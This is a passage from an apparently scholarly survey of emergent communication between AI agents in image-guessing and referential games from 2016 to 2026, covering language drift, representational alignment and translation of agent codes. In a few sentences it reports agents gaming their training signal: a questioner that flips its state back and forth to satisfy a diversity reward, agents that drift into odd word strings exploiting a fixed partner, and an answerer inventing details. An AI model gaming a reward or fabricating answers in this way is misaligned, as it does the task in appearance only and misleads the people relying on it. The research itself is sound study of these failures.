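In the animal game, every message in a conversation received the same reward. Here REINFORCE adjusts each question and answer according to the reward for that round alone, which helps separate good exchanges from bad ones. But a question gets no credit if its answer becomes useful only later. An exchange that leaves the prediction unchanged, like the second one above, gets a reward of 0, so the agents get no direct penalty for repeating themselves.

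The prediction itself improves by ordinary backpropagation, because the true list is available during training. VGG can compute that list for any photograph, so the agents can play any number of games without further human labels.

### From imitation to play

The agents learned their English from VisDial, a collection of human conversations that Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) gathered for *Visual Dialog* by pairing online workers. One worker saw only a caption and asked questions to "imagine the scene better", while the other saw the photograph and answered. Each pair exchanged ten questions and answers, and the first large release covered about 120,000 photographs. In a pilot, questioners who saw a blurred photograph instead of a caption asked about blobs, such as a pink patch in one corner.

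The workers were not playing a guessing game, so their questions did not need to distinguish one photograph from another. They often gave answers such as "I can't tell", because many reasonable questions had no clear answer in the picture. Training an agent only to imitate them does little to favour informative questions or answers.

For the guessing game, Das and colleagues used an earlier version of VisDial with 68,000 photographs. They first trained the questioner to produce the human questioner's next question and the answerer to produce the human reply. The questioner also learned to predict the VGG list from the conversation.

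The researchers then moved the agents gradually from imitating people to learning from the game's reward. At first, the agents imitated people for nine rounds and learned from the reward only in the tenth. After each pass through the data, one more round switched to the reward, until all ten used it. With a sudden switch, one odd question could have led to an odd answer and then to a conversation unlike any in VisDial. At the end, Das and colleagues also replaced the human captions with machine-made ones and continued training for five more passes.

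### Better guesses, similar answers

Das and colleagues tested the agents on roughly 9,500 new photographs. After each round of dialogue, they ranked all the photographs by distance from the questioner's prediction. By round ten, agents trained in the game placed the right photograph more than three percentile points higher than agents that had only imitated people. Three points is about 285 places in the ranking.

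The imitators improved for the first two or three rounds and then got worse, even though each answer gave them more information. The same happened to pairs in which the researchers had kept part of the system fixed during the game. Only the fully trained pair avoided the decline.

The sample conversations suggest why. For a photograph of skiers, the imitating questioner asked four times in a row whether they were wearing goggles. The game-trained questioner asked about trees and buildings and, though it also repeated itself, eventually moved on. Its partner gave fuller answers, such as "they are all wearing snow pants and jackets", while the imitating answerer said it could not tell.

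People also guessed better from the game-trained agents' conversations. Das and colleagues showed them 16 photographs and a conversation between two agents, and asked for their five best guesses. The right photograph had an average rank of 3.70 with the imitators' conversations and 2.73 with those of the game-trained agents. This is good evidence that the game-trained agents had learned to use English more informatively, and that people could still understand it.

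However, the answerer had hardly become more humanlike. In a separate test, it ranked 100 possible answers to each real question from VisDial, one of which was the human reply. The average rank of that reply improved only from 21.83 to 21.54, and a second measure, which gives more weight to top ranks, got slightly worse.

Many answers are correct without matching what a particular person wrote, as Das and colleagues suggest, but the game-trained answerer also made things up. In one of their examples, the photograph shows a cat in a kitchen. Asked what else was there, the human mentioned a knife block, while the agent answered "Toilet, toilet, toilet and top of toilet paper". The researchers acknowledge that the agent's more detailed answers are sometimes inaccurate.

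### How much the caption gives away

The caption raises a more basic doubt about the game. If it already narrows the choice to a small part of the collection, the agents can score highly without much help from the conversation. Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, tested this by rebuilding the imitating agents and damaging one source of information at a time. They measured the result on 40,000 photographs, where random guessing gives a percentile of 50:

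| What the researchers replaced with noise | Percentile after round 1 | Percentile after round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| The answerer's view of the photograph | 93.1 | 92.2 |
| The answers | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| The questions | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| The caption | 50.0 | 52.5 |

An answerer given random numbers instead of the photograph was almost as helpful as one given the photograph. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the answers changed the percentile by less than 0.3 points, even though such answers made up 45% of the replies in the validation data. By contrast, in one example a more descriptive caption moved the right photograph from about 9,000th place to about 50th.

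A scrambled caption may be worse than no caption, because its random words point the questioner towards the wrong photographs, so the fall to 50 may exaggerate how much the agents needed the caption. But damaging the photograph and the answers had little effect. The agents therefore made little use of what they said about the photograph, which is hard to reconcile with real cooperation.

Mironenco and colleagues did not test game-trained agents, which may have relied more on the conversation. The game-trained agents and the imitators had the same captions, so the captions alone can't explain why the game-trained agents did better. Some of the gain could still have come from the questioner learning to make better predictions from a caption.

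### Human partners

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) introduces GuessWhich, a game in which a person replaces the questioner instead of only reading finished conversations, as people did in the 2017 human study. The person sees a caption and a pool of similar photographs, asks nine questions, and then clicks on photographs until they find the right one. The answerer is either the imitating agent or the game-trained one.

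Each version played 280 games, ten with each of 28 people. People needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitator and 7.19 with the game-trained answerer, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also rated the two about equally for accuracy, consistency, detail, fluency and understanding of the questions and the image.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress between artificial agents did not carry over to teams with people. Their own comparison with artificial questioners suggests a narrower conclusion:

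| Questioner | Guesses with imitating answerer | Guesses with game-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitating agent | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Game-trained agent | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Changing the answerer made little difference even when both players were artificial agents. Most of the gain came from the better questioner, whose role people took in GuessWhich. So the experiment showed that the game had not produced a better answerer for people, but it did not test whether people would benefit from the better questioner. The researchers proposed testing this with a human answerer in future work.

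The choice of photographs may also have favoured the artificial questioners, which seem to do better than people in the table. For each of 80 kinds of object, Chattopadhyay and colleagues took the photograph whose VGG numbers were closest to the average for that kind. They selected ten of these as secret photographs and drew the distractors from spheres around each one, using the same numbers to measure distance. An artificial questioner that predicts typical VGG numbers for "zebra" will thus be close to the secret photograph at the centre, but people could not see these distances.

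### Asking the same thing again

Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) studied the repeated questions further in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*. They found that the questioner's internal state, which records the conversation so far, changed less and less from one round to the next. A similar state tends to produce the same question, which brings the same answer and leaves the state almost unchanged. Over time, the questioner also loses useful information from earlier rounds.

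In their version of the 2017 system, training in the game barely reduced repetition. Agents trained by imitation asked an average of 6.57 different questions in a ten-round conversation, and the game-trained agents asked 6.70. Guessing also got worse after a few rounds, although Das and colleagues had reported that their fully trained pair avoided this decline.

The researchers first tried to make successive states point in different directions. The questioner met this demand by flipping the direction back and forth, and repeated its questions in alternate rounds. They then rewarded a change in the length of the state, treated as a list of numbers. If the length changes by less than 0.1, the questioner earns an extra reward equal to half the square of the change. For larger changes, the extra reward is a tenth of the change, minus 0.005. A change of 0.05 therefore earns 0.00125, and a change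 of 0.2 earns 0.015. This reward does not depend on the wording of the questions, so it encourages variety only indirectly. It worked nonetheless:

| Agents | Different questions per ten rounds | Questions absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.57 | 51 |
| Imitation, then the game | 6.70 | 71 |
| Imitation with the extra reward | 7.45 | 146 |
| Imitation, then the game, both with the extra reward | 8.19 | 449 |

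The agents with the extra reward also guessed better. The added variety in their questions was not just noise, since people rated the conversations of the agents in the last row as more consistent, fluent and detailed. However, the new questioner assigned slightly lower probability to real human questions than the earlier one had.

Murahari and colleagues hoped that seeing more varied questions would make an answerer better at answering people. On the human questions in VisDial, it did not do significantly better than the answerer from the 2017 system. As in GuessWhich, the benefit was largely limited to the pair of agents that had trained together.

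### Language drift

Agents that begin with a human language may stop speaking it when they train only to succeed at a task. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe this language drift as a slow loss of the language's grammar and meaning. It arises in the standard two-stage procedure described in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), in which agents first learn to produce sentences from a collection of text and then train on a score for completing a task together. That score depends on whether the partner responds correctly, so a message can get the highest score even if no person would understand it.

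*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that needs to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint on its language, it might say "floopy globber". If it gets a reward for plausible English, it might say "democracy is a political system", which is fluent but has nothing to do with animals. Only a further constraint on meaning would lead to something like "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

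To measure drift, Lee and colleagues built a translation game. One agent translates a French picture caption into English, and a second translates the English into German. The reward depends only on the German, but the researchers scored both translations against human versions using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
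| Pretraining on other texts only | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent also trains on captions | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents train, with a reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus a reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When the agents were rewarded only for their German, the German improved but the English score fell by more than half. The added rewards recovered much of the English and also produced better German. Success in this game therefore did not require drift, and the code the agents had drifted into was both harder for people to read and less effective than one closer to English.

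The reward for plausible English came from a language model, which estimates how probable a sentence is. The reward for matching the picture came from a network trained to pair captions with images. Without the language model, the picture-matching reward raised the English score only to 14.2, so most of the recovery came from the reward for plausible English.

#### Keeping a link to human language

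Another remedy is to continue supervised training during the game. Das and colleagues tried this in 2017 with an answerer that learned from both human answers and the game's reward while its partner stayed fixed. This answerer matched human answers best of all their agents, with an average rank of 21.13.

Suglia, Bisk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations*, protected the questions more strictly. They used *GuessWhat?!*, a game in which a questioner tries to find a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. The part of the questioner that writes questions kept learning only from human games, while the part that guesses also learned from games between the agents. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to about 64%. This training method protects the language but rules out emergent questions, because the reward for success no longer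 shapes what the agent asks.

To reduce drift, Lu and colleagues copy an agent and train the copy, called the teacher, to complete the task. The original agent, called the student, then learns by imitating the teacher's messages, and the cycle repeats with a new copy. This method resembles the generations of agents in Task & Talk. It reduced drift and improved task success in a simple signalling game and a translation game.

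How far the photograph agents of 2017 had drifted is less clear. Das and colleagues took their human study as proof that the agents had not departed from English, but *Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020) says the agents' language had become difficult for people to understand. The human study at least partly supports Das and colleagues, because readers guessed better from the game-trained agents' conversations. But people can pick a photograph from a few informative phrases even if other parts of the conversation make little sense.

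### Separating what to ask from how to ask it

Cogswell and colleagues wanted to train a questioner for new guessing games without collecting new human conversations. They thought it very unlikely that such an agent would develop a human language on its own: "Nobody discovers French. They have to learn it." So they let the game change what the agent asks about, but not its knowledge of English.

Their questioner has three parts. A planner uses the candidate photographs and the conversation so far to select what to ask about. It encodes this as 128 symbols, each with four possible values, and a speaker turns the code into an English question. A predictor then uses the answers to choose a photograph.

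All three parts first learn from single questions about pictures. Each question comes with two similar photographs that have different answers, such as two photographs of birds for "What is in the bird's beak?", so this stage is already a guessing game with two candidates and one round. A penalty during this stage discourages the code from carrying more information than the speaker needs.

The agent then moves on to longer games, in which only the guess earns a reward and the speaker stays fixed. For the first 20 passes, the agent mainly learns to keep track of several answers, and for the last five the planner also learns to choose better questions. The games have no caption, because Cogswell and colleagues agreed with Mironenco's team that a caption leaves little for the conversation to add. The answerer, a network trained to answer questions about pictures, doesn't change during the game.

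The researchers compared this design with an agent that had no training in the longer games, and with a conventional one whose speaker could change. These are the results with nine candidates and nine rounds, where chance is 11%:

| Test | No game training | Conventional training | Fixed speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, everyday photographs | 18% | 78% | 53% |
| Correct guesses, animals | 47% | 48% | 74% |
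| Correct guesses, birds | 36% | 38% | 74% |
| Perplexity of questions, everyday photographs | 2.7 | 40.7 | 2.6 |

Perplexity is high when a language model trained on human questions assigns low probability to the agent's questions. On everyday photographs, the conventional agent guessed best, but its language had drifted badly. It had found odd strings of words that happened to draw useful replies from the particular network it was paired with. The two could not have invented a code together, because that network was fixed.

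The order changed when people gave the answers. After four answers from a person, the agent with the fixed speaker guessed correctly 69% of the time, the conventional agent 45% and the agent without game training 23%. These percentages match 34, 22 and 11 successes in 48 or 49 games, so the samples may have been small, but the advantage over the conventional agent is large. The training carried over to games with human answerers, a role people did not have in GuessWhich.

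The better questions account for only part of this success. Before the agent trained in the longer games, its accuracy averaged 72% over ten versions of the game with an artificial answerer. The average rose to 80% once the agent had learned to follow a conversation, and to 81% after the planner had trained too. Another agent, trained with questions from an unchanged copy of the original planner, reached 78%, so choosing better questions added about three points and most of the gain came from learning to use the answers.

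Keeping the speaker fixed also mattered less than one would expect from the design. When Cogswell and colleagues let the speaker change, accuracy was 82% and perplexity stayed low, although the questions were somewhat harder to understand. The first-stage penalty on the code did more to keep the language readable.

### Captions from a guessing game in 2025

By 2025, pretrained models could describe pictures fluently, and researchers could ask them to play a referential game without further training. In *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, Dutta and Dukkipati (2025) instead used the game to train such a model further. Their game, LoGIC, has no dialogue. A speaker sees a photograph and writes a caption of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a listener must use the caption to find the photograph among 1,250.

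The listener uses Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, to process the caption. A small network converts the result into a list of numbers that the listener compares with each photograph. The reward is the probability that the listener assigns to the correct photograph, so a caption that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a higher reward even if the listener still picks another photograph. The speaker writes five captions for each photograph and learns by a policy-gradient method that makes captions with higher rewards more likely.

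LoGIC raised the BLEU score against human captions from 44 to 46 when the speaker was a pretrained vision-language model from the Qwen family. A much smaller speaker, built from an image network and the language model GPT-2, reached 31, about ten points more than earlier systems trained without matched pictures and captions.

The number of candidates strongly affected what the small speaker learned to say:

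| Candidates | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 15 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 9.1 |
| 150 | 15.0 |
| 400 | 23.9 |
| 1,250 | 31.2 |

When there were few candidates, the captions mentioned only colours, which were often enough to find the right photograph. Singling out one of 15 photographs takes about 4 bits of information, while singling out one of 1,250 takes more than 10. As in the two-picture game of 2016, the agents conveyed little more than was needed to distinguish the target from the distractors.

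Captions could still become unreadable in a difficult game. When Dutta and Dukkipati replaced Phi-2 with a version of GPT-2 about an eighth the size, the BLEU score fell to 0.6 and the captions became gibberish. The listener still ranked the right photograph in its top ten in 80% of games. GPT-2 had also learned from human text, so giving the listener some knowledge of English was not enough to prevent drift.

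Most of the smaller speaker was pretrained, although Dutta and Dukkipati describe it as trained from scratch and without supervision. Its image network had learned from ImageNet, its language model, GPT-2, had learned from human writing, and both stayed largely fixed. The researchers initialised the new layers between them with Flickr8k, a collection of 8,000 photographs with human captions. The game itself needed no captions, but the speaker did not have to learn which words go with which pictures from success in the game alone.

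The game also brought modest gains when the speaker had already learned to caption. Besides the two points for the Qwen model, Dutta and Dukkipati report that a small speaker first trained on human captions improved from 32.8 to 34.3.

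## Testing what the invented messages mean, 2018 to 2026

People can read the messages of agents that start with English, at least until the language drifts, but they can't read invented symbols. Success in the game is a poor guide to what these symbols mean. In the two-picture game of 2016, for example, a sender could win just by signalling that the target was the brighter picture. From 2018, researchers looked for more direct evidence by examining the agents' internal representations, giving the agents meaningless input, scrambling their messages and trying to translate the messages into English.

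### Agents that agree with each other but not with the picture

Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt the 2016 game with the informed sender and 100 symbols, and trained 100 pairs of agents on each of its two versions. Each agent turns VGG's numbers for a picture into its own list of numbers, its internal representation. The researchers wanted to know how these representations changed as the agents learned to play.

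Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the two agents' lists using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They needed it because the first number in the sender's list may have nothing to do with the first in the receiver's, so the lists can't be meaningfully compared number by number. They calculated how similar each agent's representations were for every pair of pictures, then measured how closely the two agents' rankings of the pairs matched. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation between them.

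In this example with invented numbers, there are three pictures, two of avocados and one of a telephone:

| Pair of pictures | Similarity in VGG | Similarity in the sender | Similarity in the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado 1 and avocado 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Avocado 1 and telephone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Avocado 2 and telephone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The sender and receiver rank the three pairs identically, so their score with each other is 1. VGG ranks them in the opposite order, so each agent's score with VGG is −1. Both agents treat the first avocado as much more like a telephone than like another avocado. They can still coordinate, because the receiver only needs to represent pictures as the sender does, not as people do.

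The real agents moved in this direction. When both agents in a pair saw the same photographs, 96 of the 100 pairs learned the game. Their average score with each other was 0.98, but each agent's score with VGG was only 0.33. In the four pairs that failed, the agents agreed less with each other (0.39) and stayed closer to VGG (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). When the agents saw different photographs of the same concepts, only 19 pairs reached the 80% success threshold. These agents' score with each other was 0.90, and their scores with VGG were about 0.4.

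Photographs of the same concept were less alike in the senders' representations than in VGG. This counts against a harmless explanation for the drift, that agents that never have to tell one dog from another might come to represent all dogs alike, which would also lower their score with VGG. On a scale where the average pair of pictures scores 0, the similarity between photographs of the same concept was 1.94 in VGG, 0.57 in senders trained on the same photographs, and 1.07 in senders trained on different photographs. Among the most extreme cases, the similarity of two avocados fell from 0.82 in VGG to −0.27 in the sender, while that of a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

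### Playing with random numbers

Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave trained agents random numbers instead of pictures. These are the success rates, with chance at 50%:

| Training | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on different photographs did slightly better with random numbers than in the game they had trained for, so their code could work without objects.

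This does not quite prove that the agents ignored the objects in real photographs. A sender that had learned to signal "the more doglike picture" could do the same with random numbers, since one list will always match its representation of a dog better than the other. The fall from 100% to 72% is better evidence, because it shows that agents trained on the same photographs depended on details that another photograph of the same thing lacks.

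The researchers also swapped the target and distractor in 1,000 random pairs. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of them, which they took as a sign that the sender was comparing the two inputs. But a sender that named each input separately, using 100 symbols equally often, would also change its symbol 99% of the time.

### Messages that inform and messages that matter

A message can depend on what the sender sees without affecting what the receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls a message's dependence on the sender's observations or actions "positive signaling" and its effect on the receiver's behaviour "positive listening".

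Suppose two agents can both see the sky, and it rains on half of all days. The first sends A when it rains and B when it is dry, and the second takes an umbrella when it rains. Each message carries a full bit of information about the weather and perfectly predicts whether the second agent takes an umbrella, but that agent may be looking only at the sky. To test this, a researcher can replace A with B on a rainy day. If the second agent still takes the umbrella, the first is signalling but the second is not listening.

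Lowe and colleagues found such a case in trained agents. Two agents see a table of payoffs, which changes at random every round, then exchange messages and act at the same time. In the smallest version, each agent has two actions, and messages that always revealed the sender's next action would score up to about 0.69 on the researchers' measure of information. The agents' messages scored 0.202, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

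The researchers then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random one before it arrived. These agents could learn nothing from each other's messages, yet the messages they sent still scored 0.198. Their average reward was almost the same, 1.42 instead of 1.43.

The cause was that each agent used the same internal layer to choose its action and its message. That layer learned to separate situations by the best action, so the messages reflected the action as a side effect. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.028.

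To measure listening directly, researchers changed a message while keeping everything else fixed and checked whether the other agent's choice changed. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The agents could already predict each other's actions from the payoffs, so they learned little from the messages.

Lowe and colleagues regard success as an adequate measure in referential games because the receiver has only the messages to indicate which candidate is the target, so it must be using them if it beats chance. In a multi-step game, success does not prove that the receiver's replies matter, because the sender can see the picture and may do well while ignoring them. Researchers later tested whether the replies mattered by flipping bits in the messages.

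Lowe and colleagues recommend training a separate pair of agents without a channel and comparing the results. They consider blanking out the messages of trained agents unreliable, since a network may fail simply because it has never encountered a blank message.

### A newer vision model and harder pairs

Many researchers continued to report results from referential games without checking how the agents represented the pictures. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) returned to the problem with DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled pictures. They used 1,200 photographs of everyday scenes from the MS COCO collection and drew each distractor from the same category as its target. The sender described the target in at most two symbols from a vocabulary of 40.

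The agents again became more similar to each other and less similar to the vision model. The same happened with two other vision models, ResNet and CLIP, which suggests that VGG did not cause the 2018 result. The agents could still communicate about random noise at rates above chance.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a harder test from Winoground, a set of 400 picture pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order. In one pair, the captions are "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". Symbols for "tree" and "car" alone can't distinguish the two, so a sender that describes the scene has to convey what hit what. The agents did worse on these pairs than on ordinary photographs, and only about as well as on noise. They beat chance, but not necessarily by conveying such relations, since the two photographs also differ in background and colour.

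The researchers then tried to stop the drift by adding a penalty to the training error:

$$L_{RSA} = (1-RSA_{sl}) + (1-RSA_{si}) + (1-RSA_{li}).$$

The three scores measure how well the speaker agrees with the listener, the speaker with the input, and the listener with the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni's scores of 0.98, 0.33 and 0.33 would give a penalty of $0.02+0.67+0.67=1.36$. The penalty is zero only if all three pairs agree perfectly.

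The penalty kept the agents' representations close to DINOv2's, but the agents did no better on the Winoground pairs and could still communicate about noise. One likely reason is that the penalty affects how the agents represent a picture, not which part of that representation the sender puts into its two symbols. A sender could represent a dog faithfully and still send a message about the photograph's brightness.

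These experiments also cast doubt on topographic similarity, a common measure of compositionality. It measures the correlation between how much inputs differ and how much their messages differ, so it is high when similar pictures get similar messages. In the standard game, it had a correlation of 0.84 with the agreement between the agents' representations. The penalty also raised topographic similarity, but didn't help on the pairs that were supposed to require compositional messages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that orderly messages make it easier for the listener to copy the speaker's representations. If so, topographic similarity partly reflects that copying.

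### Two altered views of one photograph

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni had already found in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021) that changing what the agents see worked better. In their game, the sender sees only the target and sends one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver has to find the target among 128 photographs. The sender can't compare the target with the other photographs, but the agents could still agree on a low-level property such as brightness.

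To discourage this, the program randomly altered each photograph during training, separately for the sender and the receiver, by cropping and enlarging part of it, changing its colours and blurring it. A symbol that stands for a certain brightness will mislead a receiver whose version is much darker, but a symbol for dogs will usually still work, because a dog generally remains recognisable in both versions.

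The agents learned to see from scratch, using 1.3 million ImageNet photographs without their labels. Some pairs shared a vision network and others had one each. Dessì and colleagues then tested them on unaltered photographs and on images made of random pixels, where chance is 0.8%:

| Training | New photographs, familiar categories | New categories | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, separate vision networks | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
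| Unaltered, shared vision network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered, separate vision networks | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered, shared vision network | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The agents that scored highest on photographs had the least meaningful code. When the researchers altered the test photographs too, the agents trained on unaltered photographs found 2% of the targets or fewer, while those trained on altered ones still found about 65%.

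Agents that fail on noise can still have a poor code. Dessì and colleagues also trained a version of the informed sender from 2016 with 127 distractors and unaltered photographs. The agents performed at chance on noise, but the receiver found the right photograph only 31.2% of the time. The same type of sender had communicated about noise in Bouchacourt and Baroni's two-picture game, so the result of the noise test depends on the game as well as the agents' design.

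#### What the symbols matched

Dessì and colleagues checked the agents' symbols against ImageNet's labels, which the agents had never seen. They measured how much a photograph's symbol reveals about its category and vice versa, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with separate vision networks scored 0.58 if they had trained on altered photographs and 0.50 if they had not. The pair that shared a network and trained on unaltered photographs scored no better than chance.

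For comparison, the researchers took SimCLR, a method that learns visual features from altered photographs without labels, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort its features into 2,048 groups. These groups scored 0.59, so the agents had sorted the photographs about as well as the clustering algorithm, although the game rewarded them only for finding the target.

Few of the most common symbols corresponded to a single English word. The agents used one for birds on branches, another for dogs indoors, and others for objects that glow in the dark or for mammals in grass. These broad groups help explain why the agents could use their symbols for categories they had not seen in training.

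People found these descriptions by looking at the photographs, as they had with the groups of faces in *Guess Who?*, but here the labels and the noise test offer some independent support. Although nobody told the agents what to name, the researchers influenced what the agents would treat as unimportant by choosing to vary colour, framing and sharpness. If colour separated edible berries from poisonous ones, the same alterations could hide that distinction.

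### Translation without a dictionary

A code can sort photographs into sensible groups without being much like a language. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) examined how closely agents' messages resemble English by trying to translate them without examples of translated messages.

Their system is a language model trained first on English and then also on the agents' messages. It learns partly by back-translation, in which it turns a message into rough English and tries to recover the original message from the result. It does the same in reverse, starting from English sentences. This can work if the two languages have similar patterns. For example, if the agents have one symbol for surfers and another for waves, the symbols should appear together about as often as the words do in captions.

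The agents described MS COCO photographs in messages of six symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver chose among ten candidates. The English text consisted of captions for the same collection of photographs. The system was not given the pairings between captions and messages, but both sets of text covered the same subjects in the same proportions.

Levy and colleagues scored each translation against the most similar of five human captions. They also measured how well it fitted the photograph itself with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures and text. The table includes two comparisons, messages from untrained agents and Chinese captions translated by the same method:

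| Source of the text | Success with ten candidates | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with random distractors | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Game with distractors from other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Game with distractors from the same broad category, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Game with distractors from the same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
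| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | 5.65 | – |

The trained agents' messages were much easier to translate than the untrained agents', so the game had produced patterns that the translation system could use. But even the best translations covered less than a third of the distance between the untrained agents' CLIP score and the human captions' score of 0.29.

Chinese scored lower than the agents' code, but Levy and colleagues note that this may be because the Chinese collection covered only about 30,000 pictures, compared with 117,000 for the agents. The result therefore does not show that the agents' code is closer to English than Chinese is.

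The untrained agents are also a fairly weak baseline, because their messages were so irregular that the system had few patterns to learn. With a more regular code, the system could produce fluent, typical captions that share words with many human ones, whatever the picture shows. A stricter control would score each translation against the captions of a different photograph. The system sometimes added details that were not in the picture, such as a mouse. Levy and colleagues think it was padding its output to the usual caption length.

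Even a perfect translation would not prove that the symbols work like words. The agents could use a whole message as a label for a type of scene, and the system could learn that this label means "a man riding a wave". Some evidence supports this reading. When shown new photographs, the agents mostly reused messages from training instead of combining symbols in new ways, and on average at most 7% of their messages were new.

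Making the game harder did not reliably make the messages easier to translate. When all the candidate images came from one category, the agents used only 56% of their vocabulary, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on camera angle, background and the size of objects. Separate runs of the same game produced different codes. If one pair's messages about a photograph were easy to translate, another pair's messages about it were not especially likely to be.

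#### Rebuilding the picture

Comparing messages with captions misses any content that the captions leave out. In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) avoid this by training an image generator to redraw each photograph from its message and comparing the result with the original. On 5,000 new photographs, the average similarity, measured with DINOv2, was 0.247, compared with 0.022 for random strings of symbols, 0.031 for a single fixed message, and 0.438 for human captions.

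The generator can also invent plausible details, but it could do that just as well from random symbols, so the messages must have carried information about particular photographs. The method measures how much of the picture a message preserves, not how much the message resembles language, so arbitrary code numbers for types of scene could also score well if the generator learned what each number stood for.

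### Learning English after the agents' code

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) proposed training models on agents' messages before natural language, which they call corpus transfer. Such pretraining can test how closely the messages resemble a human language. *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation* explains that the closer the resemblance, the more the pretraining should help.

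In *Emergent Corpus Pre-Training Benefits Vision Language Models*, Ogunleye, Vickery and Lourentzou (2025) trained a model that handles both pictures and text, starting from scratch with photographs and agent messages, then continuing with English. They report that pretraining on agent messages improved accuracy by 108.6% on one task, locating what a phrase such as "woman with red jacket" describes.

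That figure is a relative gain, and accuracy did not rise by 108.6 percentage points. Ogunleye and colleagues' poster gives the underlying scores for this task and for answering questions about pictures:

| Test | No pretraining | Agent messages | English | Relative gain from agent messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects, validation set | 10.03 | 23.77 | 40.15 | 137% |
| Locating objects, test set A | 13.88 | 28.89 | 45.90 | 108% |
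| Locating objects, test set B | 9.72 | 18.84 | 31.34 | 94% |
| Answering questions, validation set | 49.33 | 50.61 | 56.66 | 3% |
| Answering questions, test set | 40.80 | 45.49 | 51.26 | 11% |

Pretraining on agent messages raised accuracy on test set A by 15 points, from 13.88% to 28.89%. This is a relative gain of $15.01/13.88\approx1.08$, or 108%, close to the published figure. The relative gain is large mainly because the model scored so low without pretraining. Pretraining on English raised accuracy on the same test by 32 points, or 231%, so the agent messages gave just under half the improvement that English did.

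Ogunleye and colleagues also report a relative gain of 69.6% on visual entailment, the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a picture. On this task, the model pretrained on agent messages came close to the one pretrained on English when both later trained on more English examples.

The gains show that the messages are useful training material, but a model without pretraining is a weak control. The pretrained model has practised processing photographs and predicting symbol sequences before it starts the English tasks, which might help even if the symbols meant nothing. Pretraining another model on the same messages, shuffled so that each is paired with the wrong photograph, would show how much of the gain depends on the link between message and photograph. Pretraining on messages from an untrained sender, a control that Evtimova and colleagues used in the animal game, would show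 how much depends on the agents having learned to communicate.

Some of the symbols seem to be linked to particular things. *EC-VLM* (2025), PLAN Lab's web page for the project, gives examples of messages in which symbol 2430 appears with broccoli, 3293 with zebras, and 222 with food in general. The symbols after 222 vary with the kind of food. This looks like a code with reusable parts, but these are selected examples. Judging how regular the pattern is would require counting how often 222 appears without food and how often food appears without 222.

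The researchers also used agent messages to train a version of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. On VizWiz, one of five question sets, it scored 40.03, which was 104% higher than the older model BLIP-2 and implies that BLIP-2 scored about 19.6. The questions are in English, but LLaVA-1.5 is built around a language model that had already learned from human text, so the agent messages did not have to teach it English. They could have helped connect pictures to that language model. The two models also differ in design and training data, so the 104% difference can't be credited to the messages alone.

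## Equal roles, feedback and different senses: successors of the game, 2019 to 2026

In most of the games so far, one agent described and the other guessed. Evtimova and colleagues had suggested that agents might develop a shared code if they played in larger groups and switched roles. Two members of that team, Cho and Kiela, took up the idea with Graesser. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game in which both agents look, send messages and guess.

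### Half a picture each

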